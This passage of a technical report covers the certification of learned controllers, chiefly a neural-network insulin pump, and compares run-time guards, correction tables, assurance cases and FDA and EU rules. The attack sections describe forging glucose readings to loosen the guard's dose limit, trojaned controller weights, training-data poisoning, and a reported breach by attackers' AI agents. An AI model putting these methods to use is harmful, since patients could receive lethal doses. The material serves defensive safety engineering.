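| Barrier filter with a formula | 3.25 times the baseline | Smallest correction, but begins before the limit |
| Switch with prediction | 11.31 times the baseline | Replaces the whole command, and chattered |
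| Barrier filter with prediction | 13.33 times the baseline | Much like the filter with a formula |
| Run-time certificate | Under 16 ms per check on average in the satellite test | Warned in 5 to 181 of 323 runs, depending on how far it looked ahead |

The docking and satellite tests used different tasks, so their computing times are not directly comparable. Computing time is unlikely to be a problem for a pump that doses every five minutes. It could be a problem for the pressure controller, which must respond within a tenth of a second on a processor much slower than a researcher's workstation.

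### A guard on a real robot

Jäger and colleagues also tested a switching guard on a delivery robot that had to stay within one metre of its path. For each backup controller, they spent about 100 minutes computing the states from which it could safely recover. The robot then only had to check whether its next state would be among them. Each check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at most, less than a tenth of the robot's control interval. The slowest check took almost 150 times as long as the average one, so an assessor should ask for the worst-case time. The robot also had a desktop-class processor, which few embedded systems have.

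The researchers caused faults by reversing the main controller's steering. In an idealised simulation, the guard looked one step (0.05 seconds) ahead and kept the robot within a metre of the path in all 4,000 runs. It was moderately cautious, taking over at an average of 0.44 metres from the path when it had two backups and about 0.4 metres when it had only one.

When the guard looked only one step ahead, the real robot strayed up to 11 metres from its path. The calculations had left out effects such as wheel slip. With ten steps, either backup on its own kept the robot within a metre, but a guard that switched between the two exceeded the limit three times. Every version stayed within 0.7 metres only when the guard looked 15 steps ahead.

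The proof was correct for its model, but the model did not match the robot, so the researchers chose the safe margin by experiment. An assessor should therefore treat such a margin as a test result and ask how many tests were run and under what conditions. A pump manufacturer cannot find a safe margin this way, because each failed test could injure someone.

### Safety Nets

Another kind of guard stores the network's known mistakes. Christensen and colleagues call this a Safety Net in their August 2026 study of aircraft collision avoidance, discussed in the section on testing. The network reproduces a large table of correct advice for a grid of inputs, and a smaller table corrects its errors. In flight, the software checks the smaller table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry there.

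The purpose is to save memory. Even a heavily reduced version of the original table would need at least 4 gigabytes, and a current flight computer may have 512 megabytes. The researchers built Safety Nets for simplified open-source systems that give horizontal and vertical advice:

| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Correct without the correction table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
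| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the correction table | 1.5 MiB | 221 MiB |
| Average time per answer on a workstation | 0.02 ms | 0.05 ms |

Both systems would fit on the flight computer and are far faster than the required one answer per second. In the vertical system, the corrections take up over 99% of the space. The 2.2% error rate comes to about 800,000 entries across nine networks. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would shrink the whole vertical system to about 20 MiB.

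The method makes one certification requirement easier to meet. Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, wants developers to put a limit on a network's errors on inputs outside its training data, and statistical limits are usually too loose to be useful. With a Safety Net, developers check every input on the grid and store corrections in a table, so the error there is zero. Even a poor network would meet the requirement, though it would need a larger table.

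The guarantee does not apply between grid points, where the software moves each measurement to the nearest point. Other researchers' earlier version of the method covered continuous regions, but only for a narrower problem with fixed speeds. The test systems are also much simpler than real ones. The horizontal system assumes both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that a full version would have about 1.2 billion grid points per part.

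The pump has no table of correct answers, but its manufacturer could create one by training a network to imitate an MPC controller with only three inputs, such as glucose, its trend and active insulin. With 100 levels per input, the table would have a million points, which a computer could check in seconds. But a million one-byte doses take up only about a megabyte, so the manufacturer could simply store the table instead of the network. A Safety Net is worthwhile only when the table is too big for the device but small enough to check in full.

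### Whether a certified guard is enough

Some engineers argue that if the guard is certified, the network does not have to be. *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), from the aircraft equipment maker Collins Aerospace, says that a learned component may still contain surprises but that the architecture ensures they do not affect safety. ASTM expects manufacturers to be able to upgrade the supervised function after certification with few changes to the approval. If this also held for the pump, its manufacturer could retrain the network whenever it liked.

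A rough calculation shows how much a guard can help. Let $r$ be the rate at which the network requests an unsafe dose and $p$ the probability that the guard fails to stop it. If the two are independent, the rate of harmful doses is $r \times p$. To keep this below $10^{-7}$ per hour, the upper limit for SIL 3, with a guard that fails once in 1,000 requests, the network must satisfy

$$r < \frac{10^{-7}}{10^{-3}} = 10^{-4} \text{ per hour}$$

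or less than one unsafe request in 10,000 hours. By the no-failure rule, showing this takes 30,000 hours instead of 30 million. A hundred people could provide that in 12.5 days, and the guard would protect them from most unsafe requests during the trial. A guard therefore makes the evidence about the network much easier to collect, but the manufacturer still needs some.

**Systems with no safe fallback.** Stopping insulin is safe for a while, but the wearer cannot go without it for days. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, and opening the vent valve is unsafe if the vessel contains toxic vapour. In these cases the guard only gives a person or another system time to act.

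Mehmood (2021) describes Black-Box Simplex, which doesn't need a backup controller that has been proven safe in advance. At each step, the backup proposes a series of commands meant to keep the system safe, and the guard checks the series before letting the main controller continue. If a later check fails, the system follows the last series that passed. This helps when a safe way out exists but nobody can prove that one backup controller always finds it. Jäger and colleagues warn that the checks may not finish in time on an embedded processor. The approach also can't find a safe way out where none exists.

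The guard also needs a rule against giving too little insulin because the dose limit, like the proofs about low glucose, would accept a network that never gives any. For example, if glucose has been above 250 mg/dL for three hours and the network has given almost no insulin, the pump switches to a fixed background dose. ASTM allows several recovery functions but requires them to be ranked by priority. For insulin, the upper limit on doses should normally come first, since *Glycemic Safety Tube* (2026), a design for provably safe insulin control, notes that avoiding low glucose typically takes priority over tight control of high glucose.

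Glucose could stay at 240 all day without triggering either rule. That would harm the wearer over the years, and a guard that checks one dose at a time is unlikely to prevent it. Only clinical evidence about the network can show that the treatment works.

A guard that limits 1% of the pump's 288 daily doses makes about three small corrections a day, which the wearer will hardly notice. If it limits a third of them, the guard's crude formula is doing much of the dosing. ASTM says designers should not use a guard to make up for a poorly designed function and should set an acceptable rate of false alarms.

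Phan and colleagues respond by having the controller learn from the guard's interventions. They deliberately undertrained a network for a simulated insulin system and retrained it whenever the guard had stopped insulin. The guard intervened in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the following 9,600. On a separate set of 1,000 starting states, the original network commanded an unrecoverable dose every time and the retrained one never did. The result is impressive, but the simulated patient was a simple linear model, and a pump that retrains itself during use is the hardest kind to certify. A manufacturer could instead collect the interventions and use them in its annual retraining.

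The training method also affects how a network behaves. In a separate test on balancing a pendulum, Phan and colleagues trained networks behind a filter that replaced each unrecoverable command with a safe one and used the safe one as the training example. The trained networks issued unrecoverable commands in all 1,000 test runs, while networks that had been penalized for such commands issued none. A manufacturer that trains its network with the guard on should therefore also test it in a simulator with the guard off, because the network may look safe only because the guard keeps correcting it.

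**Shared faults.** The calculation above assumes that the guard and the network fail independently, but often they will not. If the engineers used a figure of 30 mg/dL per unit in both the training simulator and the guard, the network and the guard will both be wrong when the patient exercises. Suppose that one unsafe request in 20 has a cause that also defeats the guard. Then $p$ is at least 5%, and the evidence needed about the network rises from 30,000 hours to 1.5 million. The problem would not appear in the guard's log, because the guard would have recorded those requests as safe.

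Conventional software in other industries has the same problem. *GURU* (2026) reports that the main concern about backups failing together in nuclear plants is software faults present in every identical copy. The established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) similarly recommends different algorithms or sensors, since duplicating a learned component also duplicates its mistakes. The guard should at least get its figure for insulin's effect from clinical data that the network's developers did not use.

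Running the guard on the same processor as the learned controller is another risk. Sha writes that engineers must still verify that faults in a Simplex design's complex software cannot corrupt the guard or backup, that the simple components run on time, and that they keep working despite every fault the design is meant to withstand. The pump could meet the first two requirements by running the guard on a separate chip, or by giving it protected memory and guaranteed processor time.

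Making the guard independent of the glucose sensor is harder. If a fault or an attacker sends the same false reading to both the guard and the network, the guard will calculate the wrong limit even if its software works correctly. A second sensor would help, but the wearer would have to replace and pay for another device under the skin. The chemical plant's spring-loaded relief valve avoids this problem because it shares neither software nor a sensor with the network.

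## Attacks on the controller's sensors, weights and training data

An attacker who wants a learned controller to misbehave can falsify its sensor readings, alter its stored weights, tamper with its training data or take over the server that sends its updates. The threat model in a premarket submission should cover all four attacks. A forged glucose reading affects one wearer, while bad weights sent from the update server affect all 10,000.

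### False sensor readings

The pump receives its glucose readings by radio, so anyone within range could send false ones if the pump does not check where they come from. In the earlier guard example, with a floor of 70 mg/dL, a fall of 30 per unit and one unit active, the guard cut a request for 0.8 units to 0.33 because glucose was 110. If an attacker makes the reading 150 instead, the guard calculates

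$$u_{\max} = \frac{150 - 70}{30} - 1 = 1.67 \text{ units}$$

The guard allows the request for 0.8 units, and predicted true glucose falls to 56, which the guard should have prevented. The guard's log would show a dose of less than half the limit. True glucose could fall below 56, because the network also receives the false reading and may request more insulin. If every reading is too high by $b$, the guard can let true glucose fall to $G_{\min} - b$, which here is 30 and could kill the wearer. If the attacker freezes the reading at 150, the guard no longer limits how far true glucose can fall, since it allows more insulin each time an earlier dose wears off. *KnowSafe* (2023) simulated both kinds of attack on an insulin controller, with readings shifted by 32 to 64 mg/dL or held at an old value.

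The guard and the network therefore need independent, authenticated inputs. To authenticate a reading, the sensor attaches a code computed with a secret key, and the pump rejects readings without a valid code. The inputs are independent if no single break-in can falsify both. Two glucose sensors that send their readings through the same phone app would not be independent, because malware on the phone could change both sets of readings.

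Authentication shows that a reading came from the right sensor, but not that it is correct. In *SenTrojan* (2026), researchers modified real sensors so that outside signals could falsify their readings, and shifted one temperature reading by as much as 27 °C. A sensor modified this way would still attach a valid authentication code to its false reading. The chemical plant could install a second pressure sensor from another manufacturer and shut down if the two disagree. The pump's wearer could check the sensor with an occasional finger-prick test, but could not reasonably do one every five minutes.

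The pump can also reject implausible readings, but if it rejects only jumps of more than 25 mg/dL, an attacker can stay under that limit by raising the error 5 mg/dL per reading, reaching 40 mg/dL in 40 minutes. Trained detectors look for subtler patterns. In *ROAST*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026) trained such detectors on patients whose data the simulated attacks distorted least. Across three sets of medical records, this raised the share of attacks detected by an average of 16.2% when the attacker did not know the prediction model, and by 3.93% when the attacker did. The simulated attacker did not know about the detector, though, and a real one might adapt to it. At 288 readings a day, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of them would also raise about three false alarms daily, and the wearer might soon ignore its alarms.

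### Experiments with false readings

Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024), in *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, attacked a neural network that predicts glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead. They used recorded data from six people with type 1 diabetes. The simulated attacker could change only the sensor readings and did not know the network's weights. An attack succeeded if the network classed normal or low glucose as high, which could lead a dosing system to give unnecessary insulin. Success rates varied widely between patients:

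| True glucose | Success rate, fasting (high means above 125 mg/dL) | Success rate, after a meal (high means above 180 mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 67.4% to 100% | 44.2% to 97.9% |
| Low | 72.4% to 100% | 28.0% to 100% |

These rates are less surprising given that the attacker replaced readings with values already in the high range, up to 499 mg/dL. The network was partly following its input, and the attack would probably have worked on a PID controller too. The experiment also tested only predictions, without a pump, a physical sensor, or a closed loop in which later doses could change the patient's glucose.

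In *ReLUSyn*, Kashyap, Iqbal and colleagues (2021) looked for much smaller changes that would mislead a neural network for an artificial pancreas. The network had 74 inputs, and the attacker knew all its weights. Changing a single input worked in 293 of 14,874 attempts, or about 2%. When the attacker could change all 74 inputs slightly, the attack worked on all 201 sets of readings. The paper calls the network's output an insulin dose but gives it in mg/dL, a unit of glucose, so the size of the resulting overdose is unclear. This experiment was also purely computational, but it suggests that the length of an attack matters, since someone who controls the example pump's sensor for an hour controls all twelve of its glucose inputs.

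No published experiment seems to have attacked a learned controller in an industrial process. The nearest experiment is in *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018), where false sensor data drove the reactor pressure of a simulated chemical plant to an unsafe level under a conventional controller. Training can make some learned controllers more resistant to attack. *ARMOR* (2025) reports that a learned drone controller crashed when it received false GPS positions, while a hardened version completed an average of 88% of its missions under five types of attack and never crashed. The pump has only one glucose sensor, so it cannot check a reading against other sensors as a drone can check its GPS position against its motion sensors.

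### Altered weights

An attacker could change the pump's 1,889 weights by exploiting a firmware flaw that gives access to its memory, by physically tampering with the chip, or by replacing the file at the factory. In the usual 32-bit format, changing one bit can turn a weight of 0.5 into a number with 39 digits. The guard would probably catch the resulting extreme doses, but it might miss a careful change to many weights that made every dose 10% too large.

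An attacker can hide changes to a controller from ordinary tests. Younesi, Lucia and Youssef (2026), in *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems*, added a second network to a simulated robot's neural controller. The added network had less than 5% as many weights as the original and multiplied the robot's wheel speeds by a factor that was normally 1. When the robot entered a 20-centimetre square near its charging station, the factor changed and the robot either stopped or sped up. Everywhere else it drove as before, because the original weights were intact.

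In the pump, a similar addition could multiply the dose by five after one rare sequence of readings. If that sequence made up one in 10 million possible test inputs, a million random tests would miss it with a probability of

$$(1 - 10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 90\%$$

Formal verification is a better defence here because a proof that the dose never exceeds a limit also covers the rare sequence. The engineers must verify the complete network that goes into the pump, including anything added to it. A proof would still not reveal a hidden change that kept doses within the limit.

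The pump can detect changes to the weights after installation by calculating their cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit does, and comparing it with a signed value. If it does this only at start-up, it will miss later changes in working memory. An attacker who controls the firmware can also skip the check. *DeepNcode* (2024) proposes storing weights in an encoded form that helps protect them against changed bits.

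Some attacks disturb the calculation without changing the stored weights. Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, did this on a real microcontroller of a type common in small devices. They trained hidden behaviour into image classifiers, then activated it with physical interference. The classifiers behaved normally without the interference and evaded several existing methods of detecting hidden behaviour. The attack shows that the hardware is vulnerable, but it required physical access and a network that someone had already tampered with, and it was demonstrated on image classifiers rather than controllers.

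### A guard against malicious doses

A guard can limit the harm from malicious weights, however they got into the pump. In *GlucOS*, Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues (2024) tested such a guard on 21 virtual patients. Their system compares a neural network's doses with those of a simple PID controller and limits the extra insulin the network can give to three hours' worth of the background insulin the wearer needs.

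With the normal network and no guard, the virtual patients spent an average of 88.44% of their time in the target glucose range. Venugopalan and colleagues then multiplied the network's doses by ten. Time in range fell to zero, and all the patients had low glucose throughout. With the guard on, time in range under the same attack was 78.22%, above the 70% that doctors recommend. When there was no attack, the guard lowered time in range only slightly, to 86.84%.

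This is strong evidence that a guard can stop a crude overdose, at least in simulation. Venugopalan and colleagues chose extreme attacks and acknowledge that subtler ones are possible. They also assumed that the glucose sensor's readings were correct, so the result does not apply to the false reading of 150.

In another test, the researchers used a real insulin pump attached to a stuffed animal. This time they tampered with the driver, the software that translates a dose into pump commands, so that it added, dropped or changed commands. A separate check between the driver and the pump caught every manipulation. This is the only insulin experiment described here that attacked real hardware, and it targeted conventional software, not a neural network.

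### Tampered training data

Before the annual retraining, an attacker could upload false records from compromised pumps, break into the database, or alter the software that cleans and labels the data. Suppose the manufacturer uses the records to build its simulator, and the attacker makes insulin look weaker, so that one unit seems to lower glucose by 24 mg/dL instead of 30. The network then learns to give 2.5 units instead of 2 to lower glucose by 60 mg/dL, and the patient's glucose actually falls by 75.

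If the manufacturer takes the guard's figure from the same data, the guard becomes too permissive as well. With glucose at 110 and one unit active, it would allow 0.67 units instead of 0.33, and glucose could fall to 60. Tests that use the tampered data might not reveal the error.

An attacker needs much less false data to shift the average for a rare condition than for the whole dataset. If each false record shows insulin working half as well as it really does, the attacker must falsify 40% of all records to move the overall average from 30 to 24. If the simulator treats the hours after hard exercise separately, and these account for only 0.5% of the records, the attacker needs to falsify 40% of that group, or 0.2% of all the data. The resulting network would be dangerous mainly after exercise and might look normal in an overall test.

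In their 2024 survey of 20 authorised medical devices, Elnawawy and colleagues judged that corrupting training data is harder than feeding a device false readings during use, because it requires more false data. They thought attacks on training data were most likely in hospitals, since one compromised device there can collect data from many patients. Younesi and colleagues note that most research on hidden behaviour in neural networks concerns classifiers, with much less on controllers.

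The manufacturer can restrict who may change the data, record a hash of each batch when it arrives, and investigate sudden shifts. A hash only reveals changes made after it was recorded, so it does not help if a compromised pump uploaded false records. Deleting unusual records is risky because some come from real people who respond unusually to insulin. Testing the network on clinical data that a different team collected and stored separately is more reliable, provided the data include enough examples of rare situations such as exercise.

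### The update server and signed weights

An attacker might get into the update server with a stolen password or through a flaw in its software. If the signing key is on a different machine, an attacker who controls only the server cannot make the pump accept new weights, but can still withhold security patches. The danger is much greater if they reach the computer that prepares updates, because they can replace the weights before the manufacturer signs them. Requiring two people to approve each signature makes this harder, but both may approve the altered file if it passed its tests. Sending the update to 100 pumps first would expose an obvious overdose, but probably not one that happens only after a rare sequence of readings.

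A valid signature shows that someone with the manufacturer's secret key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the weights are safe. If an attacker falsifies training records and the manufacturer then trains the network on them and signs it, every pump will correctly accept the update, because the file is the one the manufacturer meant to send. Pumps will also accept signed weights that are dangerous because of an honest mistake.

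### Incidents in the field

As of early 2024, Elnawawy and colleagues knew of no real attack on a glucose management system, and no one seems to have publicly reported tampering with a learned controller in a medical device since then. However, attackers have broken into software used to prepare training data.

In November 2026, Amazon disclosed that suspected China-linked hackers had used AI agents in September to break into a university server through MONAI Label, open-source software that research teams use to label medical images and train models on them (The Hacker News, *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software*, 2026). MONAI Label did not require a login by default, and the agents found a previously unknown flaw that let them write files outside the intended folder. They went from exploring the program's interface to writing files in about 11 minutes, and gained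 full control of the server in a later session.

Amazon confirmed one compromised server and suspected that the hackers had entered a second university's network in the same way. It reported no theft of images or patient data, according to Infobae's *Amazon identifica falla en un software médico* (2026). Nothing in the public accounts indicates that the hackers changed any labels or models, or that the breach affected a medical device.

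The breach shows that tools for preparing training data do get attacked, but it is weaker evidence that attackers want to corrupt the data. Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) reports that the operator gave the agents a list of university addresses and told them to gain access. The agents tried other ways in for nearly a day before they succeeded through MONAI Label, so they may have attacked it only because it was vulnerable. Even so, someone with full control of such a server could probably alter the labels on it.

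The developers added a fix to the source code on 19 October but did not release a corrected version until 22 November, according to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントが約11分で未知の脆弱性を発見・悪用、AWSが攻撃の実態を報告* (2026). Installing that version closes the flaw but does not show whether an intruder had already changed any files.

Attackers have also tampered with software at its source. The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2026) describes a campaign in May that put password-stealing code into dozens of open-source packages and also affected packages tied to the AI company Mistral. The report does not mention medical or industrial devices, but the stolen information included access keys. A manufacturer that installed such a package on the computer that prepares its updates could lose control of those updates.

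### Records of where a model came from

An ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM) contains little information about a model. The pump's SBOM might list "dosing weights, version 8" and a hash, but nobody publishes flaws in those weights as they would for a common encryption library. The entry also omits the training data, the simulator and the reward function, which together largely determine how the pump doses.

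CycloneDX and SPDX, two widely used formats for software bills of materials (SBOMs), now have fields for models and datasets. Manufacturers can use these fields to record how they collected and processed the data, how they trained the model, and any known limitations. Under SLSA, a framework for protecting software supply chains, the system that builds a program also issues a signed record of what it built and from which inputs.

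For the pump, each step could produce such a record. The first would contain hashes of the raw data and the cleaned data. The training record would add hashes of the simulator, the reward function and the finished weights, and the test record would identify the weights the engineers tested. An assessor could then check that the weights in the pump came from the stated training run and passed the tests. If the manufacturer later discovered false data from one group of pumps, it could quickly find every version of the network trained on that data.

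These records have the same weakness as signatures. A record can be accurate even if the manufacturer trained a dangerous network on false data, and an attacker who controls the computer that issues the records can forge them. This network is small enough that an independent laboratory could repeat the training and compare the results. If the manufacturer had fixed the random numbers and the order of calculations, the laboratory should get exactly the same 1,889 weights, and any difference would suggest that someone had replaced the file or changed the process. Repeating the training would not expose tampered data, because the second network would learn from the same data.

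## What a certification file for a learned controller would contain

When the example pump is ready for assessment, its manufacturer may have proofs about the network, a guard, a clinical trial, millions of simulated hours and a penetration test. None of these alone shows that the pump is safe to sell, and an assessor who receives them as separate reports has to work out how they fit together. The manufacturer can explain this in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

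### Claims and evidence

The manufacturer starts with a claim about the whole pump and splits it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support directly. European safety engineers have worked this way for decades, according to *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021). They often draw the argument as a diagram, but an outline can hold the same content. With the illustrative figures from the section on guards, one branch might look like this:

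- The pump gives a dangerously large dose less than once in 10 million hours.
  - The network requests an unsafe dose less than once in 10,000 hours. Evidence: 30,000 hours of use without such a request.
  - The guard misses fewer than one unsafe request in 1,000. Evidence: a proof about its code, and clinical data on how strongly insulin lowers glucose.
  - Whatever makes the network request an unsafe dose does not also make the guard more likely to miss it. Evidence: separate data, separate memory and tests with deliberate faults.

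Separate reports would probably omit the claim about shared causes, because no routine test produces it. Without that claim, nobody can justify multiplying the other two figures, and the argument fails even if every test passed.

In its 2014 guidance on infusion pumps, the FDA already suggested that manufacturers submit assurance cases, as Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues (2022) note in *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*.

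### AMLAS

Researchers at the University of York have published a method, AMLAS, for building such an argument about a trained model. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. **Scoping.** Engineers decide which of the pump's safety requirements the network has to meet. A conventional guard can take over some of them.
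2. **Requirements.** They restate each requirement in terms they can check on a network, such as "the output rounds to zero at every reading up to 80.5 mg/dL".
3. **Data.** They specify what the training and test data must contain, then check the data against that.
4. **Learning.** They train the network and justify choices such as its size.
5. **Verification.** They check the network with data kept out of training, with formal proof, or with both.
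6. **Deployment.** They install it on the real hardware, test the whole pump and show how it copes with wrong inputs and outputs.

Each stage ends with a written argument, and a problem in one stage can send the engineers back to an earlier one.

AMLAS covers only the trained component and focuses mainly on supervised learning, where the training data include the right answers. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning. This is difficult partly because the data and learning stages overlap. The reward function influences which situations the controller explores during training, so changing the reward also changes the data. The adaptation's only example so far is a delivery vehicle driving to a goal, and it has not yet been tested with a physical robot.

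### A trial run on an artificial pancreas

Bagheri and colleagues built part of an assurance case for a neural network that predicts glucose up to 30 minutes ahead and passes the prediction to a separate dosing algorithm. Much of the argument would be the same for a learned controller, although this network only makes predictions. They trained it on 40 days of simulated data, after dropping 10 of the 30 virtual patients because their records contained negative glucose values.

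The network's typical error was 3.03 mg/dL, well inside the limit of 12. The researchers then used formal verification to check whether the network had learned basic physiology, such as that meals raise glucose and insulin lowers it. At first it violated every property they checked. It satisfied some of them after the researchers narrowed the input ranges and adjusted the thresholds by trial and error. A larger network satisfied some properties that the small one violated, but it also violated one that the small one satisfied.

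Some of these violations may involve combinations of inputs that no human body produces. Even so, the result supports the method, because the prediction error alone would have impressed an assessor. The data review was also useful. It showed that the data had no information on exercise and no elderly patients, and that only 0.11% of the samples showed low glucose, the condition that matters most for an overdose. However, a manufacturer should fix the properties before checking them instead of copying the trial-and-error step.

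### The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices

No US rule requires a complete file of this kind. The closest official description is FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft guidance issued on 7 January 2025. Under the draft, the pump's manufacturer would state that the device uses AI, explain how much it automates, and describe the network in enough detail for a competent practitioner to build an equivalent one.

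The manufacturer would also explain where its training and test data came from and why they represent the intended patients. Test data should generally come from different clinical sites than the training data, and the FDA gives three geographically diverse US sites as an example of what may be enough. The manufacturer should report results separately by sex, age, race and equipment, since a good average can hide poor performance in one group. It would explain how its security tests address threats to the model, such as poisoned training data. These should include at least fuzz testing and penetration testing, although neither would reveal falsified training records.

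Most of the draft's detailed examples concern diagnosis and medical images. For controllers, it refers manufacturers to separate guidance on closed-loop devices.

The draft was not final in October 2026, when the FDA listed it among the documents it most wants to finish in fiscal year 2027 (Taylor 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). No final version seems to have appeared by early December. Manufacturers can use the draft to anticipate reviewers' questions, but even the final version will not be binding.

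### The parts of the file

The table compares the eight parts of a complete file for the pump with current rules. The AI Act entries apply from 2 August 2028.

| Part | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | Intended use and patients required, but not numerical limits | Much the same, and the AI Act adds known limitations |
| Exact identity of the certified item | Device identifier and SBOM required, but no fingerprint of the weights | Device identifier and technical documentation required |
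| Training data | Draft guidance only | AI Act requires sufficiently representative data |
| Evidence on behaviour | Clinical data required for this type of device | Clinical evidence required |
| Security evidence | Required by Section 524B | Required in general terms |
| Permitted updates | Optional, through a PCCP | Recognised by the AI Act, but not by the Medical Device Regulation |
| Field monitoring | Injury and malfunction reports required, but usually no performance plan for a 510(k) | Monitoring plan required |
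| Conditions for withdrawal | Not required in advance | Not required in advance |

The **operating domain** is the range of conditions in which the manufacturer claims the controller is safe. For the pump, it might be adults with type 1 diabetes, one type of insulin, one sensor model, glucose readings from 40 to 400 mg/dL, and a fall of 20 to 80 mg/dL per unit of insulin. The file should state what happens when a wearer crosses each limit. The pump can detect a reading of 420 and switch to its backup, but it can't detect pregnancy or a different insulin, so the manufacturer has to rely on instructions and perhaps a question in the phone app. Hawkins and colleagues require engineers to monitor such assumptions during use, and give the example of a car that returns control to the driver when it gets too dark, which a pump can't do while its wearer is asleep.

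**Identity** covers the weights, the compiled program, the guard and the processor, because a new compiler or chip can change a dose. The manufacturer can identify the software by cryptographic hashes and the processor by its part number and revision. Evidence often comes from different versions. Suppose the clinical trial used version 6 of the weights, but engineers improved them during the trial and proved properties of version 8. The trial is still some evidence for version 8, but the manufacturer has to argue how much, perhaps with a proof that the two versions' doses never differ by more than one step of 0.05 units. In its draft, the FDA asks for a similar comparison of the tested and released versions, partly so that reviewers can tell whether developers adjusted the model after seeing the test data.

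AMLAS sets four criteria for **training data**: relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. If the manufacturer trained the pump's network in a simulator, the file also needs the simulator, the reward function and an explanation of why simulated data are suitable. Gaps in the data should lead to limits elsewhere in the file. For example, if nobody over 70 contributed data, the operating domain should stop at 70 unless the manufacturer has other evidence for older wearers.

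The **evidence on behaviour** consists of the proofs, trials, simulations and guard tests, each attached to the claim it supports. The **security evidence** is mostly what the FDA already expects before clearance, but the manufacturer should also mark every safety claim that depends on this evidence.

### Field monitoring and withdrawal

A manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, but these reports can miss a gradual decline in performance. Under the draft guidance, a monitoring plan would also set out how the manufacturer will check for changes in patients, input data and users' behaviour, correct problems and inform users. The FDA generally does not require this plan for a 510(k), but may require one for a new type of device under De Novo or as a condition of PMA approval.

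*Science of Safe AI* points out that monitoring during use is limited because there is no known right answer to compare against. This is less of a problem for the pump than for most devices, because a new glucose reading every five minutes shows roughly how earlier doses worked. The manufacturer could track how long glucose stays below 70 mg/dL, the share of doses that the guard limits, and how often inputs leave the operating domain. A faulty sensor could still make all these figures look normal.

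Conditions for withdrawal turn such figures into decisions. Suppose the manufacturer expects five serious episodes of low glucose a month among 10,000 wearers and agrees in advance to withdraw the latest weights if there are 12 or more. If the episodes are independent, the chances of reaching that threshold in one month are:

| True average per month | Chance of 12 or more |
|---|---|
| 5 (as expected) | 0.5% |
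| 7.5 (half as many again) | 8% |
| 15 (three times as many) | 82% |

The rule would catch a large deterioration quickly and cause a false alarm in about 6% of years. It would usually miss a 50% increase, so the manufacturer also needs a yearly check, which would clearly show an increase from 60 episodes to 90.

The file should also specify what replaces a withdrawn controller, since wearers still need insulin. The manufacturer might return pumps to the previous weights, or to a fixed background dose for a few hours if those weights are also unsafe. The controller should also be withdrawn if there is evidence that a key assumption is false, such as a study that finds insulin responses outside the assumed range, or if a security flaw defeats a protection the safety argument depends on.

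### Trading evidence before sale for monitoring after it

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the kind of model that produces text or images. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the FDA paper's four-step scale of autonomy: a device gives information without directing anyone, directs an action, acts under a health professional's supervision, or acts on its own. A second scale covers the consequences of relying on a wrong output. The pump would be at the top of both scales if they applied to it.

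FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* sets no rules for learned controllers or anything else. It describes itself as neither guidance nor a change of policy. Formal policy could be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

One question still relevant to controllers is whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before sale if the manufacturer monitors the device more closely afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it.

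For the pump, the trade makes sense when harm would build up slowly, show up in the dose records and stop once the old weights are restored, as with slightly worse glucose control after meals. It makes little sense for an overdose that could kill someone on the first night, because monitoring would detect it too late to prevent the death.

### When a security flaw voids a safety claim

The hardest part of the file to write is where safety and security meet. The safety argument uses a failure rate, but nobody can estimate how often people will attack the pump. With 10,000 pumps in constant use, a limit of $10^{-7}$ dangerous failures per hour allows

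$$10{,}000 \times 8{,}760 \times 10^{-7} \approx 8.8 \text{ failures a year}$$

An attacker who sent harmful weights to every pump could cause 10,000 dangerous failures at once, which is as many as the limit allows in more than 1,100 years. To include this attack in the average, the manufacturer would have to show that it happens less than once in 1,100 years, which no test can show.

A security flaw can also make a safety claim false without changing any of the evidence. Suppose the network completed 30,000 hours in trials without an unsafe request, and then someone publishes a way to forge readings from the glucose sensor. The trial data are still accurate, but nobody forged readings during the trials, so the claim no longer holds for wearers whom an attacker can reach.

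Engineers have proposed several ways to argue safety and security together. One is "security-informed safety", associated with Kateryna Netkachova and Robin Bloomfield, whose work appears in the review *Security Assurance Cases* (2020). Engineers using this method go through the safety case and ask how an attacker could make each claim false. For the pump's outline, the attacker might forge the readings, replace the guard's code, or use one stolen key to alter both the guard and the network. A safety engineer could easily overlook the stolen key because they would count the guard and the network as independent.

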